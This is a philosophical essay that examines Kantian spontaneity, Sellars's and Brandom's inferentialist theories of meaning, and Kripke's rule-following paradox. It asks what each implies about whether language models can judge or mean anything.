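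The essay also criticizes Patricia Kitcher, who had proposed a functionalist reading of Kant in the early 1980s. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, including its causes and effects, and not by what it is made of. On Kitcher's reading, apperception is a kind of dependence among mental states, and my thoughts belong to one mind because the existence or content of later ones depends on earlier ones. Pippin replies that this dependence could be present without any judgment. Suppose that seeing the sun on a stone causes me to think that the stone is warm, and also that the sun warmed it. I would still not understand the connection between these thoughts unless I took the sun and the stone in the second thought to be the ones I had just experienced, and took that thought to be a claim about them.

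This is a good objection to the idea that any dependence at all will do. Each domino in a falling row depends on the one before, and the row has no point of view. But a functionalist can ask for a more demanding kind of dependence, in which the system keeps track of which stone is which and gives up the further thought if the stone turns out to have been warm before sunrise. Pippin would say that even this is only a fact about what leads to what. (Kitcher's later book, *Kant's Thinker*, gives a thinker's consciousness of her own acts of judging a much larger role.)

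### Whether a cause can leave room for a decision

I think the argument depends mainly on the word "push". Suppose two women believe that the sun warmed a certain stone. A hypnotist planted the belief in the first, and she would keep it whatever evidence she found. The second felt that the stone's shaded side was cool and checked that nobody had lit a fire nearby. Step 3 is very plausible for the first woman, since the hypnotist pushed her into the belief and she decided nothing.

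The second woman's belief may be just as fully caused. But one of its causes is the coolness of the shaded side, and if that side had been warm, she would have looked for another explanation. We would ordinarily call this deciding whether the sun was responsible. Step 4 would follow if all causation were like hypnosis, but Pippin needs a reason to think it is, and the fact that her belief has causes isn't one. Sellars anticipated something like this mistake. He thought that many philosophers, Kant included, had assumed that in a deterministic world we must be passive towards whatever made us as we are. He replied that "The past is not something with respect to which we are passive", because we are compelled only in special circumstances.

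Pippin could answer that the second woman differs from the first in more than her sensitivity to evidence. She treats the coolness as a reason, and one could list every cause of her belief without mentioning reasons. That seems right, but it does not follow that she is anything more than the system whose states are on the list.

Maraguat's main reply is a version of this point. He agrees with Pippin that describing a state as a judgment has to involve describing it as a stand a subject has taken, and that a purely causal description leaves this out. But this is a point about descriptions, and Pippin draws a conclusion from it about what kinds of being can think. In the Paralogisms, Kant criticised Descartes's followers for a similar mistake. They found that "I" has to appear in thought as a single subject, and concluded that a thinker is a single substance. Maraguat suggests that we ascribe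 genuine spontaneity to a system when we describe what it does, and find none when we analyse its parts.

He also rejects the choice between unity supplied by the self and unity supplied by experience. Sellars's computer organises its input into new units of sense, so it supplies unity without being an uncaused cause.

Maraguat's reply also has a difficulty. He says it may be convenient, or even practically unavoidable, to credit such a system with spontaneity when we describe its achievements. But a description can be useful without being true, as with Dennett's intentional stance. Maraguat also uses a thermostat as an example of something that represents nothing to itself. Having two levels of description does not settle whether a computer has original intentionality or only the derived kind.

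Pippin makes a weaker claim in *Hegel's Idealism* (1989), which Maraguat mentions in a note. In the book, calling the understanding spontaneous means only that some feature of thinking "cannot be described as empirically grounded (i.e. caused)". Sellars could accept this. But it isn't clear that Pippin had changed his mind, since the book refers readers to the essay, and he reprinted the essay in 1997.

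### Brains

A brain also looks like a merely causal system. A neuron fires because of chemical and electrical changes in and around it, and these have earlier causes. If step 4 applies to computers because they are merely causal, it applies to brains too. Then either people do not judge or their judging is not something their brains do.

Hans Jonas accepted something close to this. He argued, in Maraguat's summary, that if thought were the product of something "essentially alien to all thinking", we would have no reason to treat it as valid or as aiming at truth. This seems too quick. A person who checks a sum carefully has good reason to trust the result, and would still have it after learning what chemical processes in the brain made the checking possible. John Searle denies that a computer understands anything by running a program, but he thinks that brains produce thought through ordinary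 biological causes, so he can't object to computers on the ground that causes produce their states.

Pippin could reply, following Kant, that the brain a surgeon sees is an appearance and so belongs to the causal order, but that what underlies the brain may not. However, a computer is an appearance too. Kant says that we know nothing about things in themselves, so we don't know that what underlies a person is free and what underlies a computer is not. We treat other people as free for a practical reason, because we deal with them as people who can answer for what they do. That reason might one day extend to machines, but the argument about causes doesn't help us decide whether it will.

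### Opposed readings of Kant

Scholars still disagree about how much freedom Kant thought judging requires. Henry Allison's view in *Idealism and Freedom* (1996) is close to Pippin's. Kant says that people can act only under the idea of freedom, because someone deciding what to do can't treat the decision as already made for her. Allison argues that thinking is similar, because to judge is to take something as a reason for a conclusion, and a thinker can't regard this as merely happening in her. This is a claim about how thinkers have to conceive of themselves, so it leaves more room than Pippin's 1987 conclusion does for the possibility that they are still mechanisms.

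McLear and Ellis go further than Allison. In *On the Transcendental Freedom of the Intellect*, McLear argues that, for Kant, determinism threatened our status as rational beings as well as morality, because we exercise control even in basic acts like forming a concept. Ellis (2017), in *The Case for Absolute Spontaneity in Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, rejects any account on which our judgments come from a capacity that external conditions have fixed. That would rule out Sellars's computer, whose program came from somebody else. But evolution and upbringing seem to have fixed a good deal of the human capacity to judge, so this reading has to explain how people qualify as spontaneous.

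Andrew Brook, who called Kant the "intellectual godfather" of cognitive science, takes the opposing view. In *Kant and the Mind* (1994), he reads Kant as describing the functions that any mind must carry out, such as combining representations into one experience. On this reading, Kant's refusal to say what the thinking thing is looks like a strength, because functionalists also think that very different materials could carry out the same functions. McCormick, in *Questions about Functionalism in Kant's Philosophy of Mind*, agrees that Kant has something to offer artificial intelligence, but finds the resemblance to functionalism superficial. Functionalists usually look for the organisation that best explains what a system does, whereas Kant was asking what has to be true for experience to be possible.

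Brink rejects both kinds of reading. She thinks Kant's account of the understanding is not about responsibility or norms of belief, so Pippin's emphasis on taking a stand is misplaced. But she also denies that ordinary causal laws could explain how the understanding works, because Kant thought its activity aims at the unity that representations need to be thoughts. If she is right, the debate between Sellars and Pippin leaves out a possibility that Kant took seriously, that a power might have a built-in aim, and so not be a mere mechanism, even if nobody could hold its owner responsible for what it produced.

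### Reasons as a part of nature

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell tries to keep Pippin's view of judgment without denying that thinkers are part of nature. He uses Sellars's phrase "the space of reasons" for the network of justifications in which we place a state when we call it knowledge. The natural sciences instead explain events by showing how they fall under laws. McDowell agrees with Kant that judging is an exercise of freedom for which a thinker is responsible, and he doubts that any law of nature could serve as a justification.

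McDowell thinks philosophers are wrong to assume that whatever natural laws do not capture must be outside nature. Human children learn to talk and to give and ask for reasons, and in time this becomes as natural to them as walking. He calls the result second nature. The woman who checked the shaded side of the stone was using an ability that belongs to her life as a human animal. A neuroscientist might discover laws for every cell in her brain, but none of them would describe coolness in the shade as evidence that the sun warmed the stone.

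This seems to me the best way to keep what is right in Pippin's argument, since it lets people judge without requiring them to escape from causes. But it doesn't explain much. McDowell says upbringing opens children's eyes to reasons, but he gives no account of what changes in a child when this happens, and he doesn't think he needs to give one. O'Shea wants more. He follows Sellars in expecting an evolutionary explanation of how creatures that respond to norms could arise from creatures that did not.

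### What the readings imply for a machine

According to Pippin's 1987 argument, if a language model is a merely causal system, it is not claiming to know that the sun warmed the stone when it outputs that sentence, and a larger model or a better training method would not change this. If only the weaker 1989 claim is true, the model might still judge, but we could not tell whether it does from a complete list of its parameters and activations.

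A chatbot with a search tool is quite close to Sellars's computer. A user's question sets it going, it writes a search query, and it processes the results in a way fixed by its training. It plainly has relative spontaneity. Sellars would not infer from this that it thinks, because he would first want to know whether its words have the role in reasoning that makes them express concepts. Brook would want to know whether the machine combines its representations as Kant's theory requires, and Richard Evans designed a program, the Apperception Engine, to do this.

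Allison's reading makes the question harder to answer from the outside. A developer could have a chatbot print "I think" before every sentence, but this would show nothing, because Kant asks whether the thinker can recognise a thought as its own and reconsider it. What models can report about their own states is at least some evidence about that. On McDowell's view, obeying physical laws doesn't rule out a machine's having reasons, and we would have to ask whether training could do for it what upbringing does for a child. A child learns what counts as a reason while learning to eat, play and get on with other people, whereas a language model learns mostly from text.

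Even a machine that passed all these tests might not be a person by Sellars's standard. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, people will blame the company that sells the chatbot, or perhaps the user who trusted it. Blaming the chatbot would make sense only if it could have told the truth because it ought to. Nothing Sellars says rules out that a chatbot without this ability could still have had a false thought about the mushroom.

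## The parrot that says "red" and the norms of language

Someone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Brandom (2018) uses such a parrot in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* to show what it takes to have a concept. A child who says "That's red" may be no more accurate than the parrot, and both had to learn the words. According to Brandom, the difference is that the child knows what follows from the claim, for example that a red ball has a colour and isn't green all over. The parrot draws no such conclusions, so Brandom denies that it has the concept red.

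He also describes a case that puts a person in the parrot's position. She gets a wand whose handle lights up whenever she points it at something "grivey". It lights up for cats and doorknobs but not for dogs or microphones. She can now apply the word without error, but she has no idea what she has learned about a cat when it lights up the handle. She can only label things as grivey, not describe them, because nothing follows from calling them that. In the same way, the coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are only labels to a helper until he learns that the owner wants to throw out the boxes with red ones.

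Brandom thinks that causal theories like those of Dretske and Fodor are wrong to explain a state's content by what causes the state instead of by what follows from it. Even a lump of iron responds differently to different kinds of surroundings, since it rusts in some and not in others. Requiring the response to be learned doesn't help, because "grivey" has no content however the owner of the wand learned to use it. The criticism applies less well to Millikan, who considers what a frog does with a signal, although the signal leads the frog to snap its tongue, not to make a further claim.

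### Sellars on reports and reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, from whom Brandom took the distinction between labelling and describing, asked in 1956 what makes "This is green" an expression of knowledge, given that a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings. Sellars required that the report have authority, meaning that other people can infer from it that something green is there. He also required that the speaker recognise this authority. She must know that her saying such things in normal conditions is a reliable sign of something green. For example, a person who knows that some lamps make blue cloth look green will take the cloth to a window before saying what colour it is.

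This is the background to a much-quoted sentence about the space of reasons. As McDowell quotes it, Sellars says that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically.

The second requirement seems to lead to a regress. To know that this cloth is green, the speaker must know that her reports are reliable, and she could apparently learn this only from earlier cases in which she knew that something was green. Sellars replies that she only has to know now that her reports are reliable. She can remember occasions when she said "green" in front of green things, even if she was too young at the time for her words to express knowledge.

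Knowledge requires more than content, however. A child who wrongly calls an orange ball red doesn't know that it is red, but she has still said something about it. Sellars needed a theory of meaning to explain how her words can have content.

### Meaning as a job in the language

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, holds that to say what an utterance means is to say what kind of function it has. The German word "rot" means red because it functions in German as "red" does in English. He compares a word to a pawn, which is a pawn because of the moves it can make in chess. A bottle top could serve as a pawn if both players treated it as one.

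Words get their function from three kinds of move. In a language entry, a speaker responds to something she perceives, as when she sees a red ball and says "This is red". In a move within language, she goes from one claim to another, as from "lightning" to "thunder shortly". In a language exit, she acts on her words, as when she says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. The parrot does something that resembles a language entry, but it can't go on to make either of the other moves.

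Sellars gives even more weight to the moves speakers avoid than to those they make. Suppose Tom says "It is not raining", but is also disposed to say, seriously and when the weather matters to him, "It is raining and it is not raining". Then Tom's "not" doesn't function as negation, and it would be absurd to report him as having said that it is not raining.

Sellars applies the same theory to thought. He starts with a deliberately oversimplified picture in which thinking is candid speech, or a readiness to speak, and then models silent thoughts on speech. This is one reason his theory matters for machines, since their activations might play the same role as sounds.

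### Learning a rule without understanding it

Sellars's "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*) takes up a regress in the idea that learning a word means learning to obey a rule for using it. If learning "red" meant learning to obey the rule "Say 'red' only of red things", a child would have to understand that rule, which contains the word "red". Somebody could state the rule in another language, but then the child would need to have learned that language first.

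A child who merely happens to speak as a rule requires isn't following the rule, just as thunder isn't following one when it regularly comes after lightning. Sellars places the child's speech between obeying a rule and merely conforming to it, and calls it pattern-governed behaviour. A bee's dance has a pattern because natural selection favoured bees that danced that way, although no bee intends to produce the pattern. In a child's case, parents do the selecting by encouraging her when she says "red" in front of red things and correcting her when she says it in front of green ones.

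Parents do this because they have a view about how the child's speech ought to be. An "ought" of this kind doesn't tell the child to do anything. People ought to feel sorrow for a bereaved friend, but nobody can feel sorrow by deciding to. From how the child ought to speak, the parents work out what they themselves ought to do. The rule therefore helps to explain why she says "red" when she does, because her parents had it in mind even though she didn't. (Whether training could ever settle which of several possible patterns she has learned is a question that Saul Kripke later made famous.)

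Later the child learns to talk about words as well as balls. She can then criticise what she and other people say, and she becomes, in Sellars's phrase, "one who trains himself". Sellars warns against picturing this learning as a layer cake, with talk about things at the bottom and talk about language on top, because learners make halting attempts at everything at once.

Even an adult's inferences remain pattern-governed. Sellars imagines two men, Jones and Smith. Jones goes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that if he is entitled to state the first, he is entitled to state the second, and then states both. Only Jones has inferred one from the other, since Smith was working out what he was allowed to say. If every inference required consulting a rule first, nobody could make a first inference.

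Sellars therefore requires less of a beginner than many Kantians would. He says that a child's words can function in the way that gives them meaning even if she conforms to the rules without grasping them, although she becomes a full member of the community only when she can also criticise. If he is right, a machine's words might have meaning before the machine could recognise any standard as its own.

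### Brandom's scorekeeping

Brandom developed this theory in *Making It Explicit* (1994), which focuses on what speakers do to one another. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment and becomes responsible for giving a reason if asked. Entitlement is the right to make the claim. Someone who guesses the result of a race and announces it as fact is committed to the claim but not entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

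*Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives examples of how one claim can commit or entitle a speaker to another. Anyone committed to a figure's being rectangular is also committed to its having several sides, whether or not she has noticed. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to claim that a storm is probable, but it doesn't guarantee a storm, and the sailor may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising.

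On Brandom's view, to understand what someone has said is to know how it changes what she is committed and entitled to. He calls this keeping score, after a paper by David Lewis. Suppose that Ann and Ben are deciding whether to take a boat out, and that a listener trusts what each of them reports seeing. The listener's score might go like this:

| What happens | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann looks up and says that the sky is red. | Committed to a red sky, and so to its not being grey. Entitled, because she can see it. | Not committed, but entitled to repeat the claim on Ann's word. |
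| Ann says that there will be a storm. | Also committed to a storm. Entitled, because of the red sky. | No change. |
| Ben reads the barometer and says that it is rising, so the day will stay calm. | Still committed to a storm, but no longer entitled. | Committed to a rising barometer and a calm day. Entitled to both. |
| Ann says that this barometer rose before each of the last three storms. | Also committed to the barometer's being a poor guide. Entitled, because she remembers the storms, so she is entitled to her forecast again. | Still entitled to the reading. Still committed to a calm day, but no longer entitled. |
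| Ben takes back his forecast and ties up the boat. | No change. | No longer committed to a calm day. |

Ann enters the language when she reports the colour of the sky and makes a move within it when she forecasts a storm. Ben leaves it when he ties up the boat. Nobody can be entitled to two incompatible forecasts, although a careless person could commit herself to both.

Ann and Ben each keep their own score. The two scores can differ, and neither is official. If Ben thinks Ann has misremembered the storms, then on his score she is not entitled to her forecast.

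Brandom uses these differences to explain what it is for a claim to be about something. Suppose Ann calls the barometer a poor guide, and Ben knows, as she doesn't, that it is the most expensive instrument in the harbour. Ben can report that Ann has called the most expensive instrument in the harbour a poor guide. She would not put it that way, and Ben is responsible for the description, but he has correctly said which thing her claim is about. Eppler and Heil, in *Towards a Pragmatical Grounding of Large Language Models*, give the example of a speaker who says that Kamala Harris is vice president and a hearer who also knows that Harris was once California's attorney general. A scorekeeper can therefore combine what a speaker is committed to with what the scorekeeper takes to be true. This allows for misrepresentation, since Ben can attribute a claim about the barometer to Ann and think it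 false.

### What language models learn from text

People's writing is full of inferences. Someone writes that a ball is red and later denies that it is green, or writes that she has twenty dollars and so can afford the paperback. A model that predicts such text well has probably captured a lot about which claims support or exclude others. Piantadosi (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argues that language models therefore capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the supporting point that people don't get concepts like justice, prime number or quark directly from perception either.

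Piantadosi adds that we can find out whether a model has such meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training text or training objective. This seems right, and it means that training on text doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the relevant inferences.

Millière and Buckner report that even simple word vectors, which earlier programs computed from the contexts in which words appear, match people's ratings of how related concepts are. But two concepts can be closely related without one implying the other. "Hot" and "cold" occur in very similar sentences, yet a person who calls the soup hot has ruled out its being cold. Millière and Buckner note that theories of conceptual role usually require complex patterns of inference that work like a theory. Tests in which a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another are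 better evidence, though they can mislead too. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that models of the time often treated "The doctor was paid by the actor" as implying that the doctor paid the actor, apparently because the words were the same. Models have improved enormously since, but a correct answer alone still doesn't show which pattern produced it.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) argues in detail that Brandom's theory suits language models. It begins with the inference from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Sellars called inferences of this kind material inferences and thought this one was good as it stood, though many logicians would say it leaves out the premise that all apples are fruit. Programmers wrote logical rules into older AI systems but don't write them into language models, which learn material inferences from text and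 develop whatever formal logic they have from those inferences. Brandom's theory would lead us to expect this order, because he thinks words like "if" and "not" let people state inferences and incompatibilities that they already respected in practice.

Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer an old objection by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If brown cows are dangerous, people will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but Fodor and Lepore object that danger is not part of what "brown" or "cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way as "All bachelors are unmarried", and that Quine had already shown how hard it is to separate truths about meaning from truths about the world. The reply is fair, but it makes another problem worse. If every inference contributes to meaning, then two farmers who disagree about brown cows mean different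 things by "cow", and it becomes unclear how they can disagree. Brandom answers that they don't need identical meanings as long as each can keep track of the other's commitments, as Ben did with the barometer.

### Training as upbringing

A language model is first trained to predict text. This isn't much like how children learn language in Sellars's account, although the text follows patterns that parents and teachers once instilled in its writers.

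Preference training, in which people compare a chatbot's replies, is a closer match. The model that scores the replies, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons. If $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the other one and $r$ the score, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

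The quantity is about 0.13 if the preferred reply scores two points higher than the other, but about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training then changes the reward model to correct the ranking. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a sanction, like a parent's correction, and the comparison with Sellars is fairly sound. The raters have a view of how replies ought to be, and training shapes the chatbot to fit that view without the chatbot first having to understand a rule. The main difference is what the trainers care about. A parent who corrects "red" cares whether the ball is red, whereas a rater may prefer a reply because it is polite or sounds confident, and training then makes the chatbot sound more confident whether or not its claims are true.

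This causes trouble for another of their proposals, that truth for a chatbot is a matter of consensus between it and the people who respond to it. They imagine someone replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and expect that the model would come to believe the new claim. If the raters also approved, a consensus theory would seem to make the claim true, even though it would still be false. Brandom himself distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct, so he need not accept this result.

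The apple example doesn't show that a language model represents nothing, either. A child who had never seen an apple would also believe that apples were rainbow-coloured if every book and adult told her so. But she could discover her mistake by looking at an apple.

### Images and tools

A text-only model can't do anything like look at an apple. If a user types that there is a red apple on the table, the model receives a premise from someone else rather than making its own observation. Brandom holds a "strong" inferentialism, which counts the circumstances in which speakers apply a word, including what they perceive, as part of the word's role, while "hyperinferentialism" counts only inferences between claims. Arai and Tsugawa accept that text-only models may fit hyperinferentialism but not the strong version. They think models that also take images could fit the strong version.

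They don't consider this a serious problem for their case, but it matters a good deal for some words. A text-only model might have nearly all of the role of "prime number" but would have only part of the role of "red". It would be roughly the opposite of the parrot, since it could state what follows from something being red but couldn't detect whether an object in front of it was red.

A model that accepts images can make entries into language as well as moves within it. If it processes a photograph of an apple and outputs that the apple is red, it has made an entry, and if it then infers that the apple is ripe, it has made a move. Sellars's stricter requirement for knowledge would still apply. One could test for this by giving the model a photograph taken under orange light, then telling it about the lamp and seeing whether it withdraws its claim about the colour. If it did so across many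 unfamiliar cases, this would be some evidence that it treats its reports as reliable only in certain conditions.

Tools can give a chatbot exits from language into action. A chatbot might output "I will check the barometer" and then send a request to software that reads one. The sentence works as an exit only if it regularly leads to the request, so a chatbot that announces checks without making them has learned the words but not the exit. The reading comes back as text, which makes it more like a message from a colleague than an observation. A captain who gets the forecast by radio also depends on messages, but has experienced weather directly as well.

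A model with a camera, a barometer and control of the boat's winch could therefore make every kind of move that Ann and Ben make. Eppler and Heil argue that it wouldn't be keeping score, because a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. They consider the objection that the model still processes the earlier part of the conversation, but answer that a new commitment should alter many connected concepts, which would require changing the parameters. This answer isn't convincing, because the model's activations change with each addition to the conversation, and Ann's remark about the last three storms could affect everything the model later outputs about the barometer. Brandom requires a speaker to keep track of consequences, and he has no reason to care which part of the system does it.

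On Sellars's account of a beginner, many of a current model's words plausibly have inferential roles, especially if the model can use images and tools. Brandom's account also requires a speaker to undertake commitments, and Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the human in a conversation with a chatbot does so.

### Infants and animals

If a baby watches someone hide a toy under a cloth and then pulls the cloth away, she seems to have represented the toy as being there. But she has no words and can't give reasons. If content requires a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, neither she nor a dog that goes back to dig up a bone has represented anything. Many people consider this enough to reject the theory.

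Brandom is happy to let others apply the word "concept" to mere labels, perhaps "so as not to be beastly to the beasts", provided they don't then assume that animals can describe things. This position is reasonable if there is more than one kind of content. The baby's state could have the kind that Shea's theory explains, while only a speaker's claims have the kind that can serve as a reason. But Brandom then needs to explain how the two kinds are connected, since a child looks for balls before she learns the word "ball".

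Brandom's own examples also blur the boundary. He counts practical consequences as inferential, and says that classifying something can make it appropriate to flee from it or eat it. A monkey that takes a shape for a leopard and climbs a tree has done something like drawing a practical conclusion. Brandom would presumably say that the monkey meets only a functional norm, because nobody holds it to a standard. The disagreement is then the same as the one about the frog.

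Sellars thought, however, that a child's first noises were words only "by courtesy and anticipation", and that there is no exact moment when they become real words. He also thought that language relates to the world through what he called picturing, which doesn't depend on norms and so might extend to animals.

Fodor argued that a child can learn what "red" means only by guessing that it applies to red things, and a guess already has content. Sellars could answer that parents can shape a child's speech without her guessing anything. Language models give this answer some support, because small adjustments take them from random output to fluent inference, and hardly anyone thinks an untrained model is guessing at the meanings of words. But the support is limited, since children learn from far less language than models do, perhaps because they already have thoughts about what is in front of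 them.

### Where the first norms came from

The parents in Sellars's story think about how their child ought to speak. Their thoughts already have content, so the story explains how they pass content on but not how anyone first came to have it. Brandom's account of scorekeeping faces the same objection. Ben has to take Ann to be committed to something, and this already looks like a thought about Ann. Klemick shows in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism* how this circularity arises in Sellars's own work. Sellars explains meaning by rules about what ought to be, and explains "ought" as expressing a community's shared intentions, which themselves have content.

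One reply is that people can treat something as wrong without having a thought about it. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom imagines a community whose members must show a certain kind of leaf before entering a hut, and who beat anyone who enters without one. Their disapproval consists in the beating. However, if the rule were that people must not do whatever gets them beaten, the community could never beat anyone by mistake. Brandom agrees, and says that a beating can itself be correct or incorrect. The norms therefore rest on further norms, and he doesn't try to reduce norms to anything else. His theory may still explain how claims, reasons and aboutness depend on one another, but it doesn't explain how norms arose in a world without them.

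Arai and Tsugawa are more hopeful about fitting norms into nature. They cite a proposal by Sapalski that borrows from H. L. A. Hart's philosophy of law. An outside observer might record only that drivers tend to stop at red lights, whereas a driver treats the light as a reason to stop. Both are describing the same practice, which shows how a practice can be natural and normative at once. But the proposal doesn't remove the circularity, because the driver's point of view already includes thoughts about lights and reasons.

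A more promising reply is that the first participants already had states with the simpler content that Millikan and Shea describe. Animals that could already represent food, danger and one another might have begun to correct each other's calls, and the practice of giving reasons might have developed from this. Sellars's example of the bees suggests that he would have liked this kind of explanation. But it implies that some content doesn't depend on norms of reasoning, which a strict normative theorist would be reluctant to accept.

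The circle is less of a problem for a language model, because its trainers already have thoughts. The model might still only borrow its content from them. But children also depend on trainers, and we don't conclude that a child's thoughts are about balls only because her parents interpret them that way. Sellars would point out that the child eventually corrects her own speech, and sometimes her parents'. Arai and Tsugawa note that some developers now train models on feedback from other models. A model that gives such feedback does part of what a parent does, although people still decide what it should reward.

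## The adding machine and the difference between fitting a rule and following it

Parents can correct a child's use of "red" only so many times, and after that she has to apply the word to cases nobody has corrected her on. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes one way of applying a word to new cases correct and another incorrect. He set out an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. His main example is addition, where the right answers seem completely clear.

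### Plus and quus

Suppose that a bookkeeper has never added a number as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, since everybody has added only finitely many numbers.) A customer asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

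| Sum | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she did before today fits both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to keep using the word as she always has.

She might reply that she learned a general rule, not a list of sums. To add two piles of coins, she pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the result is 5 if one of the original piles had 57 or more coins. The sceptic can also reinterpret the words in any further rule she offers.

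Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why he doesn't dismiss it. The sceptic grants that the bookkeeper remembers everything perfectly and has access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus, then no such fact exists. Plus is simpler than quus, but this doesn't help, because simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about the facts to another, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact here to hypothesise about. The argument applies to her thoughts as well as her words, and also to what she means now, because today's use will be past use tomorrow.

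### What she would have answered

The obvious candidate for such a fact is what the bookkeeper would have said. As of yesterday, nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but if somebody had, she would have answered 125. On a dispositional account, meaning plus consists in being disposed to give such answers. Kripke raises three objections to this account, and all of them matter for machines.

Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers she can add and gives 5 for all others. Every answer she would give then fits the new quus as well as it fits plus.

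She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry, and so would answer 115 to 68 + 57. If she means whatever function matches her answers, she means a function on which 115 is correct, and she can never get a sum wrong. Causal accounts had a similar problem with the frog and the pellet.

The remaining objection is that a disposition is the wrong kind of fact. As Jackman puts it, the question is whether she *should* have answered 125, but a dispositional account shows only that she would have.

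### Kripke on machines

A machine may seem to be in a better position than the bookkeeper, since an engineer can open it and see what it does. Kripke discussed this briefly in his book and at greater length in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) explains in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke's main target was the functionalist view that multiplying in one's head consists in running a multiplication program on one's brain.

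Actual machines have limited memory, so they cannot multiply every pair of numbers. A mathematician can describe a program that has unlimited memory, but every physical device that runs it will sometimes make errors and will eventually break down. Burgess invents a function called nultiplication, which gives the product for numbers below some enormous number N and zero for the rest. If N is large enough, no calculator will ever produce an output that distinguishes nultiplication from multiplication.

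Kripke's main point is that malfunctioning isn't a physical property of a device. If a calculator shows zero for very large numbers, it is malfunctioning if it is supposed to run the multiplication program but working perfectly if it is supposed to run the nultiplication program, and we can't determine from its wiring which one it is supposed to run. This is a problem for an engineer who says that the calculator multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong, since what counts as going wrong depends on the program.

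We rarely notice this, because somebody designed the calculator and intended it to multiply. If a physically identical object had fallen from the sky, we would have no such intention to appeal to. A brain has no human designer either, so Kripke concludes that comparing thought to a program doesn't explain what makes someone's thought a thought about multiplication.

### Ideal conditions, selection and other people

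Something can have a disposition without ever showing it. Sugar in a sealed tin is soluble even if it never dissolves. Defenders of the dispositional account say that the bookkeeper may likewise be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, even though tiredness and a short life prevent the bookkeeper from always doing so.

This works fairly well for tiredness but much less well for numbers too long to read, because the bookkeeper would need a different brain to handle them, whereas we can put sugar in water without changing the sugar. Her answers would then depend on how we imagine the new brain. If we give her one that always produces sums, we have chosen plus ourselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the objection is that she has no extended dispositions, not that she has some we can't discover.

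A defender of teleosemantics would look instead at what the bookkeeper's ability was selected or trained to do. Burgess thinks that after Darwin we can say that hearts pump blood but not that pumping is what they are for, which Millikan would dispute. But even if Millikan is right, the bookkeeper's schooling and the evolution of her brain involved a finite number of cases, and quus can agree with plus in all of them.

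Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that we stop looking for a fact about the speaker alone. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, we say that a woman means green by "green" if we observe that her use of the word agrees with ours. Likewise, the bookkeeper counts as meaning plus because she gives the same answers as other people, who would correct her if she said 5.

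Fenoglio infers that a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) draw a related contrast between a person, whom other speakers hold to a rule day after day, and a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that people have already judged. This contrast is less true of training and conversation, where raters and users correct chatbots all the time.

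Wright (1984) raises a more basic worry about the appeal to other people, arguing that a community does no better than a lone speaker at fixing an objective meaning. All the people who have ever lived have together added only finitely many numbers. Their agreement explains why they would call the answer 5 a mistake, but not what made it a mistake before anyone objected.

### Whether meaning tells anyone what to do

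Kripke's claim that a disposition is the wrong sort of fact rests on the idea that meaning is "normative, not descriptive". Critics including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject this idea, known as normativism. They argue that calling 125 correct doesn't imply that the bookkeeper should say it, just as calling a child tall enough for a fairground ride doesn't imply that the child should go on it.

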